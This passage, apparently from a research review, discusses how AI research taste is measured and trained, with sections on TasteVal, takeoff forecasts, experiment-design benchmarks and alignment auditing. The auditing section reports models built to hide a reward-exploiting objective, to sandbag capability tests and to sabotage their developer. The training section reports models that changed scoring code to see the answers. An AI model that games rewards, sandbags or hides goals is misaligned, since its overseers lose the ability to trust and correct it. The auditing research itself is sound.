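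In TasteVal, adopting a useless change wastes some hours but does little other harm, so a model can have a high compute multiplier and still interpret results poorly. The same mistake would matter more in a study meant to answer a question, such as whether a training method reduces deception.

More reasoning between experiments seems to help. Opus 5's compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. On the six tasks used for this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5 at maximum effort, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. It also cost 53% more. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, listed conditions for stopping an experiment, and searched the literature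 more widely. People associate these habits with good researchers, and they appeared here without any retraining.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to use compute to run it. To test this skill separately, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, given each experiment's description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each prediction's error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. If scores had usually moved by 2 points and a prediction was off by 1, the scaled error was 0.5.

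Using the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.61. Some error is unavoidable because the same experiment does not always give the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate from repeated runs of 24 experiments that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.21. The best models' error is about halfway between those two figures and has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. At that pace, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Prediction has improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier, so better forecasts of individual scores are unlikely to account for most of the recent savings.

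### Is it taste or just optimisation?

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at optimising a metric, which is much narrower than research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn choose the problem, the data and the scoring rule, so the researcher only has to find changes that improve the score. Scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes.

The submissions support this description. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contain a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

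The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result is therefore better evidence of what the tasks reward within 40 hours than of a difference between people and models. The better model runs relied less on tuning. Most runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 ended in a tuned submission, and most runs above 0.5 ended in a composed one.

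In a note on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) offers a way to describe how much originality such work takes. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup, in 77 steps. METR graded each step by how non-obvious its idea was:

- Shallow steps adjust a setting or adopt a ready-made library.
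- Moderate steps adapt a known method in a way that takes expertise, such as increasing the amount of data per update in three phases.
- Deep steps introduce a novel idea or carry one over from a different area in a non-obvious way.
- Breakthroughs are new research that others widely adopt.

Shallow and moderate steps together produced a speedup of about 21-fold. Deep steps and breakthroughs multiplied that by only about 1.5. This suggests that a researcher who is good only at shallow and moderate optimisation can achieve most of the measurable speedup on a problem like this one.

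Speedrun times understate the value of deep ideas, however, because they don't measure benefits outside the speedrun. The breakthrough in METR's list is Muon, a new optimiser that developers have since used to train far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. TasteVal has the same limitation, since a discovery earns no extra credit for helping on other problems.

A shallow change can also take good judgment to find. METR credits four of the 77 steps to AI systems working with people, and grades all four as shallow to moderate. One of these systems, Station, discovered that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. The fix took no new idea, but finding the problem required noticing that the results did not fit the settings. METR adds that the four AI steps look much like recent human ones, and that the record does not include failed attempts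 or the compute they used.

TasteVal's limit on compute is the main reason to think that it measures more than persistence. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes two agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. They used 14,000 processor hours on about 10,000 runs, and their best result cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. An agent with that much compute can improve a number without choosing its experiments well. A TasteVal researcher has only 40 hours, so it has to choose which experiments to run. Running more experiments within the 40 hours does not seem to be enough to do well either. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write its own code, it fitted in roughly three times as many training runs, but its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed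 the coding agent.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the objection more directly by removing the validation set and scoring rule from four tasks and telling the researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the metric and might have slowed down just as much without it.

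The models' behavior in these runs is more informative than the size of the drop. They almost always built their own test. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled its guess at the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score badly. Deciding how to measure progress is part of experimental taste, and the newer model appears to be better at it. But the task description gave the models a fair idea of what the hidden score rewarded, and much of alignment research has no such score.

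Models do worse when the goal is a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which agents try to match the gains of a recent paper they have never seen. The paper's method trains a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. The evaluation covers only one paper, which Epoch chose because it had succeeded. Most human teams that set out to find a new training method also fail, so the fair comparison would be with a team given the same budget and no guarantee of a result.

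TasteVal measures part of research taste, though the objection is right that its scope is limited. Choosing which known methods to combine, what order to test them in and when to stop is a large part of experimental taste, and Opus 5.5 did this more efficiently than experts with relevant experience. TasteVal provides little evidence about invention and none about problem selection. Its results are consistent with Baig and colleagues' finding that models are close to chance at predicting which proposals alignment researchers prefer, since a model can be good at working towards a given score and poor at recognising a good project.

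### What the multiplier does to forecasts

Forecasters want a measure like this because taste and compute can substitute for each other. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development, multiplies the two:

research effort = research taste × number of experiments per month

Research effort then improves software efficiency, S, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. Improvements become harder to find as S rises, at a rate that the model calls β:

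growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that earlier forecasts also used this type of growth equation. More efficient software yields more capable AI, which has better taste. If taste rises in proportion to S^m and the number of experiments stays the same, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β).

Progress speeds up only if m is larger than β. If β is 1 and m is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 15% longer than the one before. If m is instead 1.3, each doubling takes 19% less time. The AI Futures Project calls this second case a taste-only singularity, meaning that improvements in taste alone make each doubling faster than the last, without additional hardware.

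*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) published new forecasts from the model in August 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn started from Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters from that month, in which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since GPT-5.2. When they used 4.6 in the model instead, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

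Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, and the figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points is 3.1 to 8.8, so the data do not rule out the 8 that Kokotajlo had assumed. The faster trend also covers less than a year of models, but the simulations extend it for several more years. Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points.

The most doubtful assumption is that every other part of taste improves as fast as the part that TasteVal measures. Hall and Myers summarise work of this kind as showing that AI's ability to "self-direct research" doubles every three months, but Jaffe and Sherburn chose all the problems themselves. In Hall and Myers' own test in political science, models had overtaken published work in study design but still mostly lagged in the importance of their questions. If overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental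 taste and problem selection, and problem selection does not improve, overall taste would double only every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo assumes, so TasteVal would be a reason to lower the 51%.

The extrapolation also assumes that the rate measured on one processor with quick, reliable scores holds for the huge parallel experiments that leading companies run. This assumption could bias the result in either direction. Jaffe and Sherburn think the benefits of taste may grow faster when many experiments run at once. They also note that companies may not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste, and that progress could speed up if they started.

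In a second model, Cunningham and colleagues examine when AI-driven research becomes self-sustaining. The model originally left out taste. With TasteVal's rate added, research sustains itself under most of the model's plausible settings, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, research sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and never when experiments take up more than about 30% of the budget.

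Newer forecasts have already replaced these dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of this happening by then. They all now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September of that year. METR's report, rather than a measurement of taste, was the biggest single reason they changed their minds.

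In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that experimental compute is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. The AI Futures Model calculates research effort as taste multiplied by experiments, so a company that doubles its experiments progresses as fast as one whose researchers become twice as good at choosing them. We can't distinguish these causes by observing faster progress, but we can with TasteVal, because every researcher gets the same 40 hours. Tadepalli also disputes the step from superhuman AI research to superintelligence. People who expect that step to take longer usually argue that other fields need data that AI research cannot supply, and even a very high compute multiplier on machine learning tasks would not refute that argument.

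## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

TasteVal compares models with experts because nobody knows the best possible sequence of experiments for its tasks. That comparison is unnecessary when the examiner builds the right answer into the test. In a simulated world, the examiner wrote the rules that produce the data, so a program can calculate how informative each experiment would be. When the examiner has planted a flaw in a model, a researcher's conclusion about the model can be marked right or wrong. Neither kind of test relies on expert votes or citations, and an unfashionable choice is not penalized if it works.

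### Simulated worlds

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) has ten small worlds built from published scientific models of, for example, the growth of sea cows, predators and their prey, and people's choices between money now and more money later. A language model runs up to ten experiments in a world and then predicts new outcomes.

In one world, a disease spreads at an unknown rate, and the model chooses when to count the infected. The expected share of infected people at time t is 1 − e^(−rate × t). By time 10, a rate of 0.5 has infected 99% of people and a rate of 2 practically everyone, so a count then barely distinguishes the two rates. At time 1 the shares are 39% and 86%, which makes a count far more useful. Gandhi and colleagues measure the cost of a poor choice as regret:

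regret = highest expected information gain among 100 random experiments − expected information gain of the chosen experiment

GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested. Qwen2.5-32B chose less informative experiments but still predicted well in some worlds, so good predictions do not prove that a model chose its experiments well.

More data did not always help. On a scale where lower is better and 0 is the error from always predicting the average outcome, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.54 to −1.06 over ten experiments on the disease, but rose from 0.32 to 0.87 on the choices about money. Models often did better when Gandhi and colleagues hid what the numbers stood for. When a model knew what they stood for, it sometimes started from a strong assumption and kept it even when the data contradicted it.

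### Where the choice goes wrong

*BoxingGym* shows that models of that generation chose poorly, and a study of the game 20 Questions helps to explain why. In the version that Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used, one model knows the name of an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and another has 20 yes-or-no questions to find it. Their method, also called BED-LLM, divides the choice of a question into steps:

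1. The model lists possible answers and discards any that contradict the replies so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. It estimates how likely a "yes" would be for each possible answer.
4. A program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the best one.

In an illustration by Choudhury and colleagues, a questioner is trying to identify someone, and the replies so far point to a man born in the 20th century. The reply to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which only 0.17 would remain if the questioner knew who the man was, so the question gains 0.80 bits of information about his identity. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, because the reply has 0.89 bits of uncertainty and 0.88 would remain even if the questioner knew who he was.

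Changing one step at a time shows how much each contributes. These are GPT-4o's success rates on 100 targets of each type:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Picked from the proposed questions by its own judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Asked the question with the least predictable reply | 88% | 64% | 49% |
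| Calculated the gain without discarding contradicted answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

When GPT-4o chose questions by its own judgment, it found only 50% of the celebrities, compared with 86% for the full version, even though both used the same method to list answers and propose questions. It could write good questions but often failed to recognise which was best. The fourth row shows that the formula helps little when the questioner has lost track of the evidence. Across six models and all three types of target, BED-LLM's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of direct prompting. It also improved film recommendations based on five questions about a user's taste, though by less.

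### Newer models against a calculation

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested ten models, including some from 2026, on 200 simulated chemical reactions. Each reaction follows one of 20 known mechanisms. In each of five rounds, the model chooses the starting amounts of three substances and learns how well every mechanism fits the measurements so far. At the end, a program picks the best-fitting mechanism, so a model's accuracy depends on which experiments it chose, not on how well it read the final results.

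Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat two simple strategies: a fixed set of widely spaced experiments and an automatic search that ignored the chemistry. GPT-5.4 only matched the fixed set, and Qwen3-32B did worse than both strategies. A program that approximated expected information gain by simulating all 20 mechanisms beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models. This gap suggests that developers should let an agent calculate expected information gain whenever someone can write down the hypotheses. It does not show that the models reason badly, because the program had simulation tools that they lacked.

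Kuroki and colleagues also had AI judges grade the models' reasoning. Almost every model could identify which mechanisms still fitted the data, but the weaker ones had trouble designing an experiment to distinguish them. In one case, two models had narrowed a reaction down to the same four mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, which would stall one of the four but not two of the others. The other proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the difference the experiment was meant to test.

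Across the ten models, the grade for experiment design correlated with accuracy at 0.92, although one of two human experts agreed only loosely with the AI judges on that grade. Telling models to follow each step of good reasoning raised their prediction grades but did not change any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. A grader who reads only the reasoning could mistake a well-explained experiment for an informative one.

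Another common decision is whether to test something new or repeat a promising result. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. Three spent most of the budget re-testing candidates that already looked promising. In an artificial data set, one model made the opposite mistake of relying on single readings, and all five ended with a worse candidate than a simple script did.

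### When the list of explanations is incomplete

Kuroki and colleagues gave every model the complete list of mechanisms, which a real researcher never has. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) lets the list grow. A language model proposes explanations as equations, and ordinary statistical software weighs them and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If the best explanation predicts a new result badly, the software prompts the language model for more explanations.

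In one simulated enzyme reaction, this happened after 6 and 15 experiments, and the second request produced an equation that sharply reduced the error. Across simulated enzymes, diabetes patients and nerve cells, the agent learned more from a given number of experiments than GPT-5.6 Luna did when it chose its own experiments and predicted outcomes directly. Better experiments explain only part of this advantage. In the nerve-cell test, Luna still predicted worse than the agent when Murphy gave Luna the results of the agent's experiments, so the statistical fitting also helped.

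The method reveals a missing explanation only when a prediction fails. If every test were short, it would miss the deception in the earlier example, where a model deceives people only during long tasks.

### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody can write down the equations of a large language model, so alignment researchers use real models with planted flaws. For an auditing game in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high rewards by exploiting errors in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. In another game, some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and investigators who could only query the models failed to identify which ones.

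AI agents can replay an auditing game because they start afresh each time, whereas people can't once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three auditing agents. One uncovered the hidden objective from the game by Marks and colleagues. Another builds tests for particular behaviours and produced valid ones 88% of the time. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

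Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave a person and an auditing agent five models to investigate together (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, January 2026). Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and two were harmless. The pair identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because a method that wrongly flags 30% of harmless models would still clear both 49% of the time (0.7²).

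*AuditBench* is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

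The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. One extra tool made the model continue raw text instead of answering a user, which can reveal what it would otherwise hide. This tool did not help when the agent had to write the texts itself, and in two-thirds of the runs the agent never used it. When another model wrote many varied texts for the agent, success rose to 58.0%. The agent could have found the evidence earlier, but it did not run the experiments that would have uncovered it. Another tool let the agent choose the first words of a model's reply, but it often chose words that the model would probably have said anyway, so it learned little from the result.

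The agent also misread results. Some summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery. A tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have. The agent then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

These rates are weak evidence about the best current agents, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. They also don't show whether an agent can make a sound decision, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and had ten guesses, so it could avoid committing to one answer.

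### A proposed test with a budget

An alignment researcher has limited time, pays for every experiment and must eventually decide whether a model is safe to release. None of the tests above combines these conditions. *BoxingGym* leaves out costs, and Kanke's agents ranked experiments without having to give any up.

*Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In each of 30 invented cases, a model has improved after gaining six new components, and an agent has to plan an experiment to find out why. The agent chooses which components to remove and how often to repeat the comparison, given stated prices and a budget. Its score is the information gained per unit of cost, as a percentage of what the best affordable design among 693 achieves. DeepSeek scored 74–77% and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 53–61%. In a separate set of 60 cases, 18 people with research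 experience compared possible next steps, and their judgments had an average correlation of 0.73 with information per unit of cost.

Maximizing information per unit of budget is the wrong goal for a researcher who cannot save what is left over. With a budget of 8 units, a design that gains 1 bit and uses 3 units has a better ratio than one that gains 1.6 bits and uses all 8, but the researcher learns less from it. The score also measures only the information gained and leaves out any decision that depends on it.

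The following test is a new proposal that nobody has run. It would work like this:

1. The examiner prepares a private pool of models, some with planted flaws and some without.
2. The examiner runs every experiment on the menu many times to measure how often it detects each flaw.
3. A researcher, either a person or an AI system, receives a model from the pool, a description of each experiment with its price, and a fixed budget. The researcher picks experiments one at a time and sees the results, but has to judge from the descriptions how well each experiment works.
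4. When the budget runs out, the researcher releases the model or holds it back.

Suppose 60% of the models are harmless, 20% agree with users who are wrong, and 20% secretly favour one government. Releasing a harmless model earns 10 points, releasing a flawed one loses 20, and holding a model back earns 0. The researcher knows all this and has 5 units to use on experiments. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that no experiment gives false alarms and that repeated runs are independent.

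| Experiment | Price | Detects agreement with wrong users | Detects secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a mistaken user | 2 | 90% | 0% |
| Policy questions about several countries | 3 | 0% | 80% |
| Examination of the model's internals | 5 | 75% | 75% |

A researcher who releases only models that pass every experiment can expect to earn

value of the plan = 0.6 × 10 − 20 × share of all models that are flawed but pass

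Without experiments, releasing every model would earn 6 − 8 = −2 points on average, so it is better to hold them all back and earn 0. Running the conversations and the policy questions lets flawed models through in 6% of cases (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2) and is worth 4.8 points, the most that any plan can achieve with 5 units. Examining the internals lets them through in 10% of cases and is worth 4.0. Running the conversations twice, the kind of re-testing that Karim and Keon observed, lets them through in 20.2% of cases, including every model with a secret loyalty, and is worth 1.96. As shares of the best plan's value, the three plans score 100%, 83% and 41%.

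The examiner can score the final decision separately from the choice of experiments. Suppose a researcher runs the best pair of experiments and the model passes both. Of the models that pass both, 91% are harmless (0.60 ÷ 0.66), so a researcher who still holds the model back has misjudged the evidence, despite choosing the right experiments.

Calculating a plan's value also removes luck from the score. Even under the best plan, researchers release a flawed model 6% of the time. If the examiner counted only the points that researchers actually earned, distinguishing a plan worth 4.8 from one worth 4.0 with reasonable confidence would take about 900 models per plan, more than any group of human researchers could audit.

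People would get the same menu, prices and budget as AI systems, and each test would use new models so that nobody already knows the flaw. The examiner could also vary the budget, as *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) does for everyday agent tasks. With 4 units instead of 5, running the conversations twice becomes the best plan, and a researcher with good judgment should notice the difference. In a harder version, the examiner would not reveal which flaws are possible, so the researcher would have to think of them.

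### Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones

The main weakness of the proposal is that its detection rates come from planted flaws. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the flaws were planted. With the same 14 behaviours, the agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained with the combination of methods that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on those trained with the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, which may make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that develop gradually.

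This could reverse the ranking of the plans. Suppose the policy questions detect 80% of planted loyalties but only 30% of natural ones. Against natural flaws, the conversations and policy questions together would let through 16% of models and be worth 2.8, while examining the internals would still be worth 4.0, so the worse plan would get full marks on the test. If examining the internals works mainly by detecting traces of the planting, the test would instead overrate it. If it caught only 40% of natural flaws, it would be worth 1.2, which is a quarter of the best plan's value rather than the 83% it scores on the test.

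An examiner can reduce the problem by planting each flaw in several ways and trusting a comparison between plans only if it comes out the same each time. The pool could also include flaws that arose by accident in ordinary training and that developers later confirmed. But developers can confirm only the accidental flaws that existing methods have found, so the pool would still lack those hardest to detect.

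## Attempts to train research taste

A flaw in a measure of research taste does more harm when the measure is used as a training reward than when used as a test, because the model tries many variations and training reinforces whatever scores well. Researchers have based rewards on citations, experimental results, and records of what people decided or wrote during their research.

### Citations

Tong and colleagues trained two models, a judge and a proposer. For the judge, they built SciJudgeBench, which has 720,341 pairs of papers taken from 2.1 million that appeared online by the end of 2024. The papers in a pair come from the same field and period, but one has clearly more citations. The judge reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks the paper it expects to have more citations.

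During training, the judge answers each question several times. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A formula then compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the judge's answers more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. If the judge always gets a pair right, or always gets it wrong, all its answers have zero advantage and it learns nothing from that pair.

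The proposer's task has no right answers, so its reward comes from the trained judge. The proposer reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several ideas for follow-up work, and the judge compares every pair of ideas. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If four ideas win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

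Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward is always 0.5, whatever the ideas' quality. The best of four poor ideas gets the same reward as the best of four excellent ones. The rewards therefore can't show whether the proposer is improving, so someone has to compare its new ideas with its old ones.

The larger of the two main judges has 30 billion parameters. Tong and colleagues tested it on new pairs with several kinds of label:

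| What the label measures | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Tong and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but a starting score that far below chance means it had nearly always picked by position. Some of the improvement in weaker models therefore comes only from answering consistently when the order changes.

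The 30B judge did about as well as GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. In computer science, GPT-5.4 scored higher, 87.5% to 83.5%. Training thus brought a fairly small model to the level of a leading model from early 2026, but not clearly beyond it.

The judge's skill partly carries over to other fields. A version trained only on computer science papers scored 76.4% across all fields. It reached 70.9% in physics, up from 64.4% before training, while the version trained on every field reached 81.2%. This is mildly encouraging for alignment, which has far fewer papers to train on than physics.

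These scores come from easy choices, because Tong and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in citations. The conference pairs probably had large differences in review scores too, since those scores are so noisy that even a perfect judge could hardly reach 88.5% on random pairs. None of these tests measures the finer judgment a funder needs to choose between two good proposals.

A paper can attract citations because its topic is crowded or its laboratory is famous, regardless of its quality. Tong and colleagues tested how much of the judge's success such cues explain. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers were linked to the same professor, and when both were on closely similar topics. So the judge has learned more than which topics and laboratories are popular. It could still have learned to prefer clear abstracts or broadly useful tools,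 and it cannot learn to value work whose importance the field recognises only decades later.

### Ideas that a judge prefers

Tong and colleagues trained two proposers, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, using rewards from a judge with 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then compared each proposer's ideas with those of its untrained version and decided by majority vote which had more potential impact. The 30B proposer's ideas won 81.5% of the time and the 4B proposer's won 76.5%. The results were similar for seed papers published after the training period (83.0% and 76.0%).

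No human rated the ideas, and nobody carried any of them out. The judge was trained on citations, but the ideas have none, so the only evidence that they are better is that other language models prefer them.

One comparison suggests that citations were not the main cause of the improvement. Tong and colleagues also trained the 30B proposer with a 4B judge that had not been trained on SciJudgeBench, and the proposer's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. That is 23 points above an even contest, or nearly three-quarters of the 31.5-point improvement. Much of what the proposer learned may be how to write ideas that language models rate highly.

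The 30B proposer also won 54.2% of its contests against the three stronger models, up from 30.3% before training. Those three models also made up the panel, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

The set-up also leaves out a large part of problem selection. Each seed paper was already highly cited, so the proposer never had to decide which area deserved attention.

### Executed experiments

Rewards from experiments do not depend on anyone's opinion of an idea. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. They used it on two problems. The first was to improve an algorithm for training a small model to do mathematics, where the model reached 48.0% accuracy with the standard algorithm. The second was the NanoGPT speedrun, where their starting program took 35.9 minutes.

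They first tried evolutionary search, which leaves the model unchanged. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas. From the second round on, some ideas combined earlier successes and the rest had to be new. The share of new ideas started at half and shrank as the search went on. This did better than asking for the same number of ideas all at once without showing the model any results.

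The best recipe for the mathematics problem reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same problem. This lead means little, because the search selected the recipe from hundreds of attempts by their scores on the same questions used for the reported result. In the speedrun, the search cut the time to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was already below 2.1 minutes.

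Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the 69.4% recipe in an early round, mostly by simplifying the algorithm and tuning its settings, and then stopped improving.

Si and colleagues then used the same scores in reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose ideas. Any idea whose code failed received a reward of 0. On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve.

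Even the final average is below the 0.48 that the standard algorithm achieves without a new idea. Failed ideas pull the average down, and avoiding failures may account for much of the rise. If every idea that ran scored 0.45 and every failure scored 0, increasing the share of ideas that ran from 56% to 76% would raise the average from 0.253 to 0.343, even if the ideas were no better.

The model's behaviour fits this explanation. Ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to fail, and the model learned to reason less. In the speedrun, it increasingly proposed two simple changes, swapping one standard component for another and averaging saved versions of a model. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

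Training on the average reward thus favours safe ideas with small gains. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while a bold idea scores 0 in 50% of cases, 0.45 in 40% and 0.70 in 10%. The bold idea averages 0.25, so training discourages it. But a laboratory that tries 20 bold ideas has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reaching 0.70 at least once, while 20 safe ideas never score above 0.50. As in Weitzman's search problem, only the best result counts, so the chance of a great success should matter more than the average.

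Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer answers and penalising ideas that resembled one another. They stopped after seeing no clear benefit in the first rounds.

Neither method produced general research taste. Evolutionary search stores its results for one problem in a list and leaves the model unchanged, so the model is no better at the next problem. Reinforcement learning did change the model, but Si and colleagues trained it on one problem at a time, and it mainly learned a few tricks for one program. They also did not check whether the best ideas work on larger models or other data.

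Models can also cheat when their ideas are scored by running them. While developing the speedrun problem, Si and colleagues several times found that a model had changed the program so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. They had to lock the scoring code to prevent this.

### Choosing which experiment to run

A model can also use past results to choose among experiments, which is closer to experimental taste than proposing them. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) studies how much an agent would benefit from better choices of experiment when it spends 24 hours on one GPU improving a machine learning program. The study involved no training, but its results show how much a model trained to choose experiments could help.

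At each step, the agent writes 15 possible changes to its program. A language model, given the scores of earlier programs, compares the changes in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. In a second version, the model first spends five minutes on small pilot experiments, such as training for fewer rounds. Foster and colleagues scored the agent on 20 tasks, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result.

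| How the agent chose | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By reasoning | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| After pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 | not a practical option |

The last row shows the most that a perfect choice at each step could achieve, because the rejected runs did not count toward the agent's time limit. Reasoning captured 42% of the possible gain and pilot experiments captured 70%. The improvements are only just statistically significant. A run with either method beat a randomly chosen run without it about 59% of the time, and both confidence intervals start barely above 50%.

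Foster and colleagues also measured accuracy at picking the better program in 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs. Three leading models that only read the programs were right 65–67% of the time, and pooling their reasoning raised this to 69%. With five minutes of pilot experiments, accuracy was 79%, and with four hours it was 84%. When small, short experiments are possible, running one improves a choice more than consulting additional models does. Many alignment questions do not allow this, however, because the behaviour may not appear in a small model or a short run.

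Records like these could train a chooser, but Foster and colleagues point out that their labels are biased. They labelled each program with the best score achieved by it or any program developed from it. The agent always builds on the program that is currently ahead, so one that starts slowly is rarely developed further and looks worse than it is. A model trained on these labels would learn to favour quick wins, much as the one trained by Si and colleagues did. Kanke has released a data set without this particular bias, since it includes the outcomes of experiments that agents had ranked last, but its 415 experiments are too few for most kinds of training.

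### Learning to predict which idea wins

Mule and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to pick the better of two published methods, using about 10,600 pairs, all from natural language processing. Training raised its accuracy from 20% to 77.1%. The final score is more impressive than it looks because an answer again counted as correct only if the model chose the better method in both orders of presentation.

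The skill transferred only partly to other fields. On leaderboards from areas such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the trained models mostly scored 46–49%, about the same as GPT-5 without training. The best version scored 67.5% on the test set that Wen and colleagues built.

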